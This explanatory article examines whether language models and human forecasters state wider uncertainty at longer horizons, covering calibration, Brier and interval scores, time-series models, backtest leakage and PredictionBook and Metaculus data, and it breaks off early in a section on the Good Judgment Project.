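# Do language models become less certain as they forecast further ahead?

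## What a forecast horizon is and how stated uncertainty is scored

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date that settles its outcome. Weather services and central banks forecast at several horizons at once, and people now ask large language models the same kinds of questions. Most events are harder to predict the further away they are, so a forecaster who accounts for this will usually report more uncertainty about distant events than about near ones.

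Suppose that one euro buys 1.10 dollars today (all figures in this example are invented). A sensible forecaster might give 1.10 as the best guess for both next week and three years from now, but with a wider range for the later date. The forecaster might be 90% sure that the rate will be between 1.08 and 1.12 next week, and 90% sure that it will be between 0.88 and 1.38 in three years. The same forecaster would then put the chance that the euro is above 1.08 at about 95% for next week and about 55% for the later date. How fast a range should widen depends on how the quantity moves, and some probabilities rise with the horizon. For example, the chance that the euro touches 1.30 at some point before the deadline is close to zero for a week and perhaps 20% for three years.

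Stated uncertainty is the doubt a forecaster reports, as a probability or a range. A prediction interval is a range given with a probability, such as 0.88 to 1.38 at 90%.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that it is a property of a whole set of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. A common check is to group the forecasts by stated probability and plot that probability against how often the events in each group happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

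Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. A forecaster who states 95% for events that happen 80% of the time is overconfident, and so is one who states 5% for events that happen 20% of the time. For prediction intervals, the test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain it only 70% of the time is also overconfident, because the intervals are too narrow. An underconfident forecaster states probabilities that are not extreme enough or intervals that are too wide.

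A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of forecasting the temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July from the historical record for that date. This forecast is calibrated by construction and is the same whether it is made a day or a year ahead, but a day ahead it leaves out what the weather map could add. It lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, or how decisive the probabilities are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated. This means giving narrow ranges for next week and wide ones for three years out, each as narrow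 as the available knowledge allows.

### Getting a number out of a language model

The simplest way to get a model to state its uncertainty is to ask. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives a model the text of a question from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, and records the probability it returns. For factual questions, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) prompts the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. For quantities, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks for lower and upper bounds that should contain the true value with 90% probability. It tests three conditions, in which the model gets the question alone, the question with some background, or the question with a tool for searching a fixed collection of news articles.

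Researchers can also build an interval without asking the model for one. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to ask the model the same question many times and cut off the extreme answers at each end. The other is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The resulting intervals may differ from the one the model writes when asked for its bounds.

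The probabilities a language model attaches to text are easily confused with forecasts. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that sentence as a piece of text. If a model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a question about the euro, the figure reflects the phrasing of the prompt and the habits of written language as well as anything about exchange rates. Kim and Kang point out that the same answer has a different token probability after a different prompt.

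*ConfTuner* (2025) points out that a stated probability such as "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens, whereas a conventional classifier outputs a number directly. The model could have written other digits, and each had its own probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to calculate a confidence from these probabilities. The researcher stops the model's answer at "0.", reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow, and takes an average weighted by those probabilities, counting each digit at the middle of its range (0.95 for a 9, 0.65 for a 6). With 60% on the 9 and 40% on the 6, the average is 0.83, although the model would most often have written a number starting with 0.9. So one model can yield at least two different confidences for one question. A person who consults the model sees only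 the written one, and either may be well calibrated when the other is not.

### The Brier score

Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, so researchers usually report a score that reflects both. For yes/no questions they usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

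Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised this score at the U.S. Weather Bureau because forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system was in use. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 rather than the modern 0 to 1. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

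The arithmetic bears him out. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the first term vanishes only when p equals q. A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports true beliefs is a proper scoring rule.

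The same algebra splits the average score over many questions into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Group the forecasts by stated probability p, and let w be the share of forecasts in a group, q the frequency of the event in that group, and m the frequency over all the questions. Then

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so higher values are worse. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the overall frequency, and so how well the forecaster separates likely from unlikely events. The third, outcome uncertainty, depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who states the overall frequency every time and therefore has no resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013)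 uses this to derive a test of whether forecasts are useful. Resolution should be larger than reliability, because otherwise the forecaster would have done at least as well by stating the overall frequency.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving a probability of 80% on 50 of them and 20% on the other 50. The event happens in 35 of the first 50 (70%) and 15 of the second 50 (30%), so the overall frequency is 50%. Reliability is 0.1² = 0.01, resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and outcome uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. If the forecaster had stated 70% and 30% instead, reliability would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21.

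This matters when comparing questions at different horizons. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might say 90% or 10%, equally often, about next week, but only 60% or 40%, equally often, about three years from now. The Brier score is 0.09 for the near questions and 0.24 for the far ones. The whole difference comes from lost resolution, because the forecaster is not overconfident at either horizon. A Brier score that worsens with the horizon therefore shows that accuracy falls, but not whether stated confidence fell enough to match. The third part of the score, which depends on how often the events happen, can also mislead. If only one in ten of the far events happens, stating 10% every time scores 0.09, and the far questions look as easy as the near ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations; otherwise the difficulty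 of the questions gets mixed up with the skill of the forecaster.

### Scoring a range

Coverage on its own is a poor target for intervals, because, as Qin and Andriushchenko note, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage. The interval score deals with this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

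Here α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so for a 90% interval α is 0.1, and each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score. An outcome inside the interval adds no penalty. Lower scores are again better, though Gneiting and Raftery write the score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an interval of 1.05 to 1.15 for the euro in three years' time, and the rate turns out to be 1.25. The interval is 0.10 wide and misses by 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.10, where lower is better. The wide interval from the beginning, 0.88 to 1.38, scores 0.50. If the rate had been 1.10, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 0.10 against 0.50. The factor of 20 determines how wide the best interval is. Moving the upper bound outwards by a small step always adds that step to the score, but takes off 20 times as much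 if the outcome lies beyond the bound. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above the bound is greater than one in 20. The best upper bound leaves a 5% chance above it and the best lower bound leaves 5% below, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving the interval they believe has a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

The interval score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a question about populations would far outweigh one about interest rates when scores are combined. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms before scoring. Well-calibrated intervals also widen as the horizon grows, so the interval score, like the Brier score, gets worse even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

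### What a pooled figure can hide

Most tests mix questions with different horizons and report one calibration figure for all of them, which can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster answers 200 questions, half due in a week and half in three years, and states 80% on every one.

| Questions | Stated probability | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 due in a week | 80% | 95 (95%) | 0.07 |
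| 100 due in three years | 80% | 65 (65%) | 0.25 |
| All 200 | 80% | 160 (80%) | 0.16 |

The forecaster was underconfident by 15 points on near questions and overconfident by 15 points on far ones, but these errors cancel out when the questions are pooled. Calibration then appears perfect, because the forecaster stated 80% and 80% of the events happened. Applying the three-part division of the Brier score to the pooled questions does not reveal the errors either, because the reliability term is zero. Stating 95% for near questions and 65% for far ones would have improved the score from 0.16 to 0.1375, and the pooled division would have counted the whole improvement as resolution. A failure to adjust for distance can therefore be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

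The pooled figure also depends on the mix of near and far questions. If the forecaster behaves the same way but answers 180 near questions and 20 far ones, 92% of the events happen. The forecaster then looks underconfident overall, and the pooled figure doesn't show the problem on the far questions.

Intervals have the same weakness. If 90% intervals cover 98% of near outcomes and 82% of far ones, they cover 90% of an even mixture. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to group the forecasts by some other variable and check each group separately. Here, the grouping has to be by horizon.

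### Superforecasters, and two ways of testing

The human benchmark comes mostly from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the U.S. intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. They were called superforecasters, a term that now covers anyone with a record of top accuracy in such tournaments. The organisers ranked accuracy by Brier score. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the scoring used Brier's original scale, so those scores must be halved to compare them with modern ones. Because superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved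 within months, it does not guarantee that they are well calibrated at five years.

Researchers can test a language model's forecasts in two ways. In a live test, the model forecasts events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but say it is impractical for evaluating models quickly. A live test at a horizon of three years takes three years, by which time the model is out of date. Researchers therefore often use retrospective tests, or backtests. They choose a past date, try to limit the model to what was known then, and ask about events that have since been settled. Backtests give results immediately but risk leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

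*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) distinguishes the as-of date, which is the latest date from which a genuine forecaster could have had information, from the training cutoff, which is when the model's training data end. A question settled between the two dates is open to leakage because the training text may report the outcome. A question settled after the cutoff avoids this leakage, provided that the model has no search tool. This limits how far ahead a retrospective test can measure forecasts without leakage. If a model's training data end in January and the test takes place in December, no leak-free question can have been settled more than eleven months after the training data end, however early the as-of date.

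The training cutoff complicates live tests too. If a model without a search tool makes a forecast in June about an event in July, its horizon is one month by the calendar. But if its training data stop in January, its knowledge is already five months old by June.

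## How fast uncertainty should grow with the horizon

How fast uncertainty should grow depends on the question. The range around an exchange rate forecast should keep widening for years, while the range around a seasonal temperature forecast should stop widening within weeks. When an event can happen at any time before a deadline, a forecaster may reasonably be more certain about a distant deadline than a near one. Simple models of these cases show how much uncertainty a well-calibrated forecaster would state at each horizon.

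### Quantities whose changes add up

In a random walk, a quantity moves by an independent random step in each period. If the steps average zero, the best guess for every future date is today's value, and only the spread changes with the horizon. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, derives the spread from the rule that the variances of independent steps add up. If one step has a standard deviation of σ, h steps have a variance of hσ² and a standard deviation of σ√h. The interval for a forecast four steps ahead should therefore be twice as wide as the interval for a forecast one step ahead.

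If a price's monthly changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the best guess. The interval is ±3.3% at one month, ±11.4% at twelve months and ±25.5% at sixty. A forecaster who keeps the one-month width but still states 90% covers only about 37% of outcomes at twelve months and 17% at sixty. Widening the interval in direct proportion to time is also a mistake, because the twelve-month interval would be ±39.5% and contain practically every outcome.

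The size of a single step is also uncertain. Nau applies the rule to the daily dollar-euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2009, which behaved almost exactly like a random walk. With a starting rate of 1.418 dollars per euro, the 95% interval for four weeks ahead runs from 1.350 to 1.486. When Nau estimates the daily movement using only data from 2008 onwards, a more turbulent period, the interval is about 65% wider, running from 1.306 to 1.530.

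If the quantity has a trend, errors in estimating it grow faster than the square root of time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the cost of a technology as a random walk with a trend, and divides the forecast error into the shocks that accumulate and the error in the estimated trend. A forecaster who estimates the average step from n past steps makes an error with variance σ²/n, and projecting the trend h steps ahead multiplies that error by h. The total variance is then

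σ²(h + h²/n)

With 60 months of history, the 90% interval for the same price becomes ±12.5% at twelve months and ±36.0% at sixty. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, considers errors of this kind less serious than those caused by choosing the wrong model or by changes in the world after the model is fitted. Both problems tend to make intervals from textbook formulas too narrow.

### Quantities that return to their mean

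Some quantities, such as economic growth rates, tend to go back to a normal level after a shock. The simplest description is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). In each period, the distance from the mean is φ times the previous distance plus a new shock with standard deviation σ, where φ is between −1 and 1. With φ = 0.8, a shock retains 80% of its effect after one period and 64% after two. *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* derives the variance of the forecast error by adding up the shocks still to come, each reduced by the time it has had to fade:

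V(h) = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2h−2)) = σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

As h grows, φ^(2h) approaches zero and the variance of the forecast error levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²), which is the variance of the series. The best guess moves from the current value toward the long-run mean. The table compares the 90% intervals for the three models, with σ set at 2 percentage points a month in each.

| Model | 1 month | 12 months | 60 months |
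|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | ±3.3 | ±11.4 | ±25.5 |
| Random walk with a trend estimated from 60 months | ±3.3 | ±12.5 | ±36.0 |
| Mean-reverting series, φ = 0.8 | ±3.3 | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |

Once the interval stops widening, the forecaster knows nothing beyond the historical record. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2017) call a forecast useless when the variance of its errors is at least as large as the variance of the quantity being forecast, and they propose tests for the horizon at which this happens. In the AR(1) model, the share of the variance that a forecast can explain is φ^(2h). With φ = 0.8, this is 64% at one month, 26% at three months and 0.5% at twelve, so at horizons of a year or more the forecaster should quote the historical range.

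Applying the rule for one kind of series to another gives badly wrong intervals. *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990) criticises the habit of multiplying the one-step error by √h for every series, because this is correct only for a random walk. For the mean-reverting series in the table, it would give ±11.4 at twelve months, about twice the correct width. *Simple forecasting models* describes the opposite error, in which fitting a straight trend line and treating deviations from it as temporary produces intervals that hardly widen with the horizon and are usually too narrow. The width also doesn't have to grow steadily. Chatfield gives the example of seasonal sales, where the interval can be wider near the seasonal peak than in a later, quieter month.

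Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested which model suits which economic variable. They used 136 annual series, most running from the 1870s to 2020, and built 68% intervals for the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. For variables that plausibly return to a mean, such as growth in GDP per person, half of the AR(1) model's coverage rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For variables that wander, such as short-term interest rates, the random walk did reasonably well, typically covering 58% to 77% of outcomes at 10 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years, but the evidence at that horizon is thin. The outcomes for GDP growth run from 1919 to 2020, which is only long enough for two non-overlapping 50-year periods.

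### Events that can happen at any time

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. In the simplest model, the event has a constant hazard rate λ, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that it has happened by horizon h is

p(h) = 1 − exp(−λh)

If an event has a 5% chance of happening each quarter, the chance that four quarters pass without it is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance that it happens within a year. Over five years, or twenty quarters, the chance that it happens is 64%.

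| Horizon | Chance that the event has happened | Expected Brier score of a calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 year | 18.5% | 0.15 |
| 3.4 years | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 64% | 0.23 |
| 10 years | 87% | 0.11 |

Uncertainty first rises and then falls. At three months the forecaster is 95% sure that the event will not have happened, and at ten years 87% sure that it will have. Moving every probability towards 50% as the horizon grows would correctly raise the forecast above 5%, but never above 50%, so the ten-year forecast would be at least 37 points too low. For events with a fixed date, as specific knowledge runs out, the forecast should approach the share of similar events that happen, which is often not 50%. If one in ten bills of some kind becomes law, a forecaster who knows nothing else about such a bill should say 10%.

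*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses the constant hazard rate to explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. The half-life is the horizon at which the chance reaches 50%, and it stays the same however long the wait has already been. In the example, an event that has not happened after two years still has a 5% chance of happening in the next three months. But its chance of happening before a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches.

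Ord also explains that the average hazard rate of a group can fall over time even if each case's rate is constant, because the high-risk cases drop out early. Suppose that half the events in a set have a 9% chance per quarter and half have a 1% chance. The average is 5%, as before, and 18% of the events happen within a year, almost the same as with a uniform rate. But within five years only 52% happen, rather than 64%. A forecaster who cannot tell which kind of event a question concerns should therefore say 52%, and would be overconfident to extend the three-month figure and say 64%.

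Small differences in a question's wording can change the answer a great deal. In the earlier example of a price that moves by 2% a month, the chance that the price will be more than 5% above today's level on a given date is 0.6% at one month, 23% at twelve and 37% at sixty, and it never exceeds 50%. The chance that the price will reach that level at any time before the date is about twice as large, because a random walk without a trend that has reached the level is equally likely to finish above or below it. A forecaster who overlooks the words "at any time" would answer 37% instead of 75% at sixty months, and so can look badly miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

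### Testing whether a forecaster adjusts

The most direct test of intervals is to measure their coverage separately at each horizon. With 100 independent questions per horizon, the measured coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 37% but not a fall to 87%. *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series* ran such a test on a published method for building intervals, using simulated data. The intervals shrank too quickly as the horizon grew, and in some series coverage fell to half the stated rate.

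Researchers can also test the widths without waiting for outcomes. They plot the logarithm of the width against the logarithm of the horizon and measure the slope. The slope is 0 if the width stays constant and 1 if it grows in direct proportion to the horizon. The right slope for a random walk is 0.5. For the mean-reverting series in the earlier table, it is about 0.2 between one and twelve months and almost zero after that, so researchers have to know what kind of series the question concerns.

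A forecaster can have the correct slope and still be overconfident. If its intervals for a random walk are half the right width at every horizon, the slope is still 0.5, but the 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes. Measuring both slope and coverage distinguishes this uniform overconfidence from a failure to adjust for the horizon.

The equivalent for probabilities is to check calibration separately at each horizon. Comparing only the average stated probability with the overall frequency of events is not enough, because a forecaster who says 90% and 10% when the right probabilities are 60% and 40% can pass that check.

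Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive further tests for forecasts of the same outcomes at several horizons. More information is available shortly before an outcome than long before it, so the best possible forecasts cannot have a smaller average squared error at a longer horizon. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of these forecasts plus their average squared error, so the forecasts cannot vary more at a longer horizon.

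For probabilities, this is the three-part decomposition of the Brier score, with reliability at zero and resolution equal to the variance of the forecasts. Suppose half the events in a set of questions happen, so outcome uncertainty is 0.25. If a calibrated forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 a month ahead, the probabilities should have a variance of 0.15. If the score is 0.20 a year ahead, the variance should be 0.05, with most of the probabilities much closer to 50%. A forecaster who is less accurate at a year than at a month, but whose probabilities are just as spread out, has failed to adjust for the longer horizon.

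We can check whether forecasts vary less at longer horizons without knowing the outcomes, which is useful for questions that will take years to settle. But Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that this tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Someone could generate a random series unrelated to the real one, forecast that series sensibly, and pass. When Patton and Timmermann examined the Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, conventional tests often found no departures from the best possible forecasts, while some of their multi-horizon tests did.

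### Why near and far questions are hard to compare

Most tests of language models compare one set of near questions with a different set of far ones, instead of asking the same questions at several distances. The two sets may therefore differ in other ways. Suppose a forecaster is overconfident by 20 points on technology and calibrated on elections, regardless of the horizon. If technology makes up a fifth of the near questions and four fifths of the far ones, and the rest are about elections, the average overconfidence is 4 points on near questions and 16 on far ones, even though distance has no effect.

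Real question sets differ this much. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) separated questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, into those about events with a scheduled date and those about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Elections accounted for 25.3% of forecasts on scheduled events but 2.8% of those on unscheduled ones, while technology accounted for 3.2% and 10.5%. The base rates also differed, at 31% for scheduled events and 26% for unscheduled ones.

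To correct for this, Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely a question was to be of each type, then gave more weight to forecasts on questions whose topics were unusual for their type. For example, a technology question with a scheduled date counted for more than an election question with a scheduled date. They also compared forecasts of both types by the same person. Researchers could use the same weighting to balance the topics of near and far questions.

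Hoga and Lehmann do not correct for difficulty, arguing that harder questions make forecasts less sharp but do not affect their calibration. This is reasonable for forecasters who can recognise hard questions. But a forecaster who states 80% on easy and hard questions alike becomes more overconfident as the questions get harder, even at the same horizon. A comparison of language models across horizons should therefore control for difficulty, which Zhang and Stadie suggest measuring by a human crowd's forecast at the time.

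Zhang and Stadie also found that models' scores depend on how long after the training cutoff a question is settled. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, which rules out leakage from the training data. Relative to the crowd, four of the five did significantly better on questions settled earlier than on those settled later, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. They attribute the difference to knowledge going stale. Far questions usually settle later than near ones, so anyone who simply compares the two can mistake stale knowledge for an effect of the horizon.

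Sorting questions by how long they took to settle creates another false pattern. Imagine 1,000 questions with a one-year deadline, each about an event with a 5% chance per quarter, and a forecaster who correctly states 18.5% on all of them. About 50 of the events happen in the first three months. If a researcher treats those 50 questions as the short-horizon group, every event in the group happened, so 18.5% looks far too low. Among the other 950, about 14% happen, so 18.5% looks too high. Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias" and decline to sort forecasts this way. The horizon has to be the time from the forecast to the deadline, which the forecaster knew at the start.

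Retrospective tests can introduce the same bias when researchers keep only questions that already have an answer. If the 1,000 questions had a five-year deadline and the test took place after one year, the only settled questions would be the 185 or so where the event had happened. A calibrated forecaster would have given each of these events a 64% chance, but all of them would have happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for anyone who knew they had been settled. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. In the example, this means waiting the full five years.

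### Scoring events that can settle early

Hoga and Lehmann prove that even a proper scoring rule can reward distorted forecasts if forecasters value early payment and receive their scores as soon as the outcome is clear. In their example, forecasters predict whether Alice will win a best-of-three match after she has won the first game. She can win the match in the second or third game, but she can lose it only in the third.

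Let q be the true chance that Alice wins the match and a the chance that she wins it in the second game. The forecaster values a payment after the second game (1 + r) times as much as one after the third, and receives a fixed sum minus the Brier score. For a stated probability p, the expected penalty, as the forecaster values it, is

(1 − q)p² + (q + ra)(1 − p)²

The extra term, ra, appears only where Alice wins, because only her victory can come early. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

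p = (q + ra) / (1 + ra)

This equals q when r or a is zero or when Alice is already certain to win, and is otherwise higher than q. If each game is a coin toss, q is 75% and a is 50%, so with r at 20% the forecaster does best by stating 77%. If the question is instead whether Bob will win the match, the forecaster does best by stating 23%, although his chance is 25%.

The argument extends to forecasts of when an event will happen. Here the forecaster states, for every date t, the chance that the event will have happened by then, and the score adds up the squared errors over all dates. Without discounting, the best report at each date is the true chance, F(t). With discounting at a rate r, each possible time of occurrence T carries the weight exp(−rT), and the report that minimises the weighted squared error is the weighted average

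G(t) = F(t) × E[exp(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[exp(−rT)]

where E stands for the expected value. Times up to t carry at least as much weight on average as all possible times together, so the fraction is never below 1 and G(t) is never below F(t). Suppose that an event is equally likely at every moment of a period. The true chance that it happens in the first half is 50%. If a payment at the end of the period is worth 82% of one at the start, the best report is 52%, and if it is worth only 37%, the best report is 62%.

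The Metaculus data fit this prediction. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 scheduled events with 798 that could happen early but could not be ruled out early. After the corrections for topic and forecaster, events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if they were scheduled and 36.4% if they could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time and could happen early, the average forecast was 79%.

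Besides being impatient, people might simply overestimate how likely sudden events are. Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation by pointing to events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as a team winning a tournament. Forecasts for these were on average lower than for scheduled events, as the theory predicts, but the set was small and the pattern less clear. The theory also implies a larger distortion for longer waits, but half the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, too short a range to test this.

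The proof requires only that some outcomes count for more than others, so it could apply to a language model even though the model is not impatient for payment. Training a model on questions as they settle, and stopping before their deadlines, would have a similar effect because only events that happened early would count.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies. Organisers could increase later rewards to offset discounting, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate. They could remove rewards, but this would also remove the incentive to be accurate, though reputation would remain a motive. They could correct the forecasts afterwards, but they would need to know how much people distort them. In most cases, Hoga and Lehmann prefer asking whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and withholding the score until that date, even if the answer is clear sooner. Asking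 about several dates recovers some of the lost detail about timing. It also provides a simple check on the forecaster, because the chance that an event has happened cannot fall as the date moves later.

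## How skilled human forecasters' confidence changes with distance

Skilled forecasters often state more uncertainty about distant events than about near ones, but most of the evidence on whether they state enough comes from forecasts made less than a year ahead. Economists, the best-documented group, give ranges that are too wide a few months ahead and too narrow two years ahead. At horizons of five years or more, the scored forecasts come mainly from 47 people who answered questions about nuclear weapons and national borders.

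### Two public forecasting sites

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where people, mostly hobbyists, record probabilities for future events. The blogger niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, collected about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus, all on yes/no questions that had settled. The PredictionBook data are individual forecasts, while the Metaculus data are readings of the site's community forecast, with at most 101 per question. Half the forecasts from each site were made within about four months of the answer. The earliest were made ten years ahead on PredictionBook and almost four years ahead on Metaculus.

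niplav calculated the Brier score of each forecast and correlated it with the time left until the question settled. If accuracy falls with distance, the correlation should be positive, because higher scores are worse. It was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so distance explained almost nothing. niplav later repeated the analysis with 228,872 individual forecasts from Metaculus, and the correlation rose to 0.08. Even then, the fitted Brier score increased by only 0.025 per year of distance, from 0.157 just before settlement.

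Comparing whole questions gave a similar result. Questions that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores on PredictionBook (a correlation of −0.05), and Metaculus showed no detectable relationship. But when niplav followed each question separately, forecasts improved as resolution approached. Each extra day before resolution added about 0.003 to the Brier score on Metaculus, and slightly less on PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts. These slopes can hold only over short periods, because the Metaculus slope would take the score past the worst possible value within about a year.

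The results differ because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the distant future. For example, a two-month question about a close election might score 0.24 at the start and 0.10 in the last week, while a three-year question about whether a country's population will pass some round number might score 0.05 at the start and 0.01 at the end. Both questions become easier with time, but the three-year question has lower (better) scores throughout. niplav suspects that this is Simpson's paradox, where a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

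Following a single question has a drawback too. A commenter in the forum discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* points out that a question about whether something will happen by a certain date becomes a different question as time passes. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in any year. A year before the deadline, a calibrated forecaster gives it a 20% chance. A month before the deadline, if it still hasn't happened, the forecaster gives it 2%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.02, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting the near future than the distant future.

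niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. With the larger Metaculus dataset, one type of curve put this point at 638 days and another at 111 days, so the data do not settle the matter.

These figures don't show whether forecasters lowered their confidence with distance. To find out, we can compare their actual Brier score with the score they would expect if their own probabilities were right, which is the average of p(1 − p). The expected score is lower when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. The table gives both scores for 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook.

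| Time until the question settled | Forecasts | Actual Brier score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasters were more decisive and more accurate on the most distant questions, and about equally overconfident at every distance. The Metaculus community forecast, however, became less decisive with distance. Its expected score rose from 0.17 for horizons under a year to 0.19 for longer ones, while its actual score rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Its confidence therefore fell by about as much as its accuracy, and it was somewhat underconfident in both ranges.

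A bias towards "yes" did grow with distance. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters said they would, and the shortfall was larger beyond a year. A simple correction, fitted to half the PredictionBook forecasts by people who had made at least 25, turns a forecast of 70% into 64% at horizons under a year, 53% at one to three years and 49% beyond five years. Even people with more than 100 forecasts had this bias. It doesn't show in the table because forecasters gave most distant events less than a 50% chance. Those events happened even less often than predicted, so the low forecasts were too cautious, which offset the overconfidence of the high ones.

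Forecasters may have given too much weight to how plausible an event sounded and too little to how rarely such events happen. The bias could also come partly from measuring distance by when a question settled instead of by its deadline. The previous section showed that this makes even calibrated forecasts look too high at long horizons. We therefore cannot tell from the data how much of the growing bias is real.

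### The Good Judgment Project

Superforecasters have a stronger claim to skill than the average user of these sites, but most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, as Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

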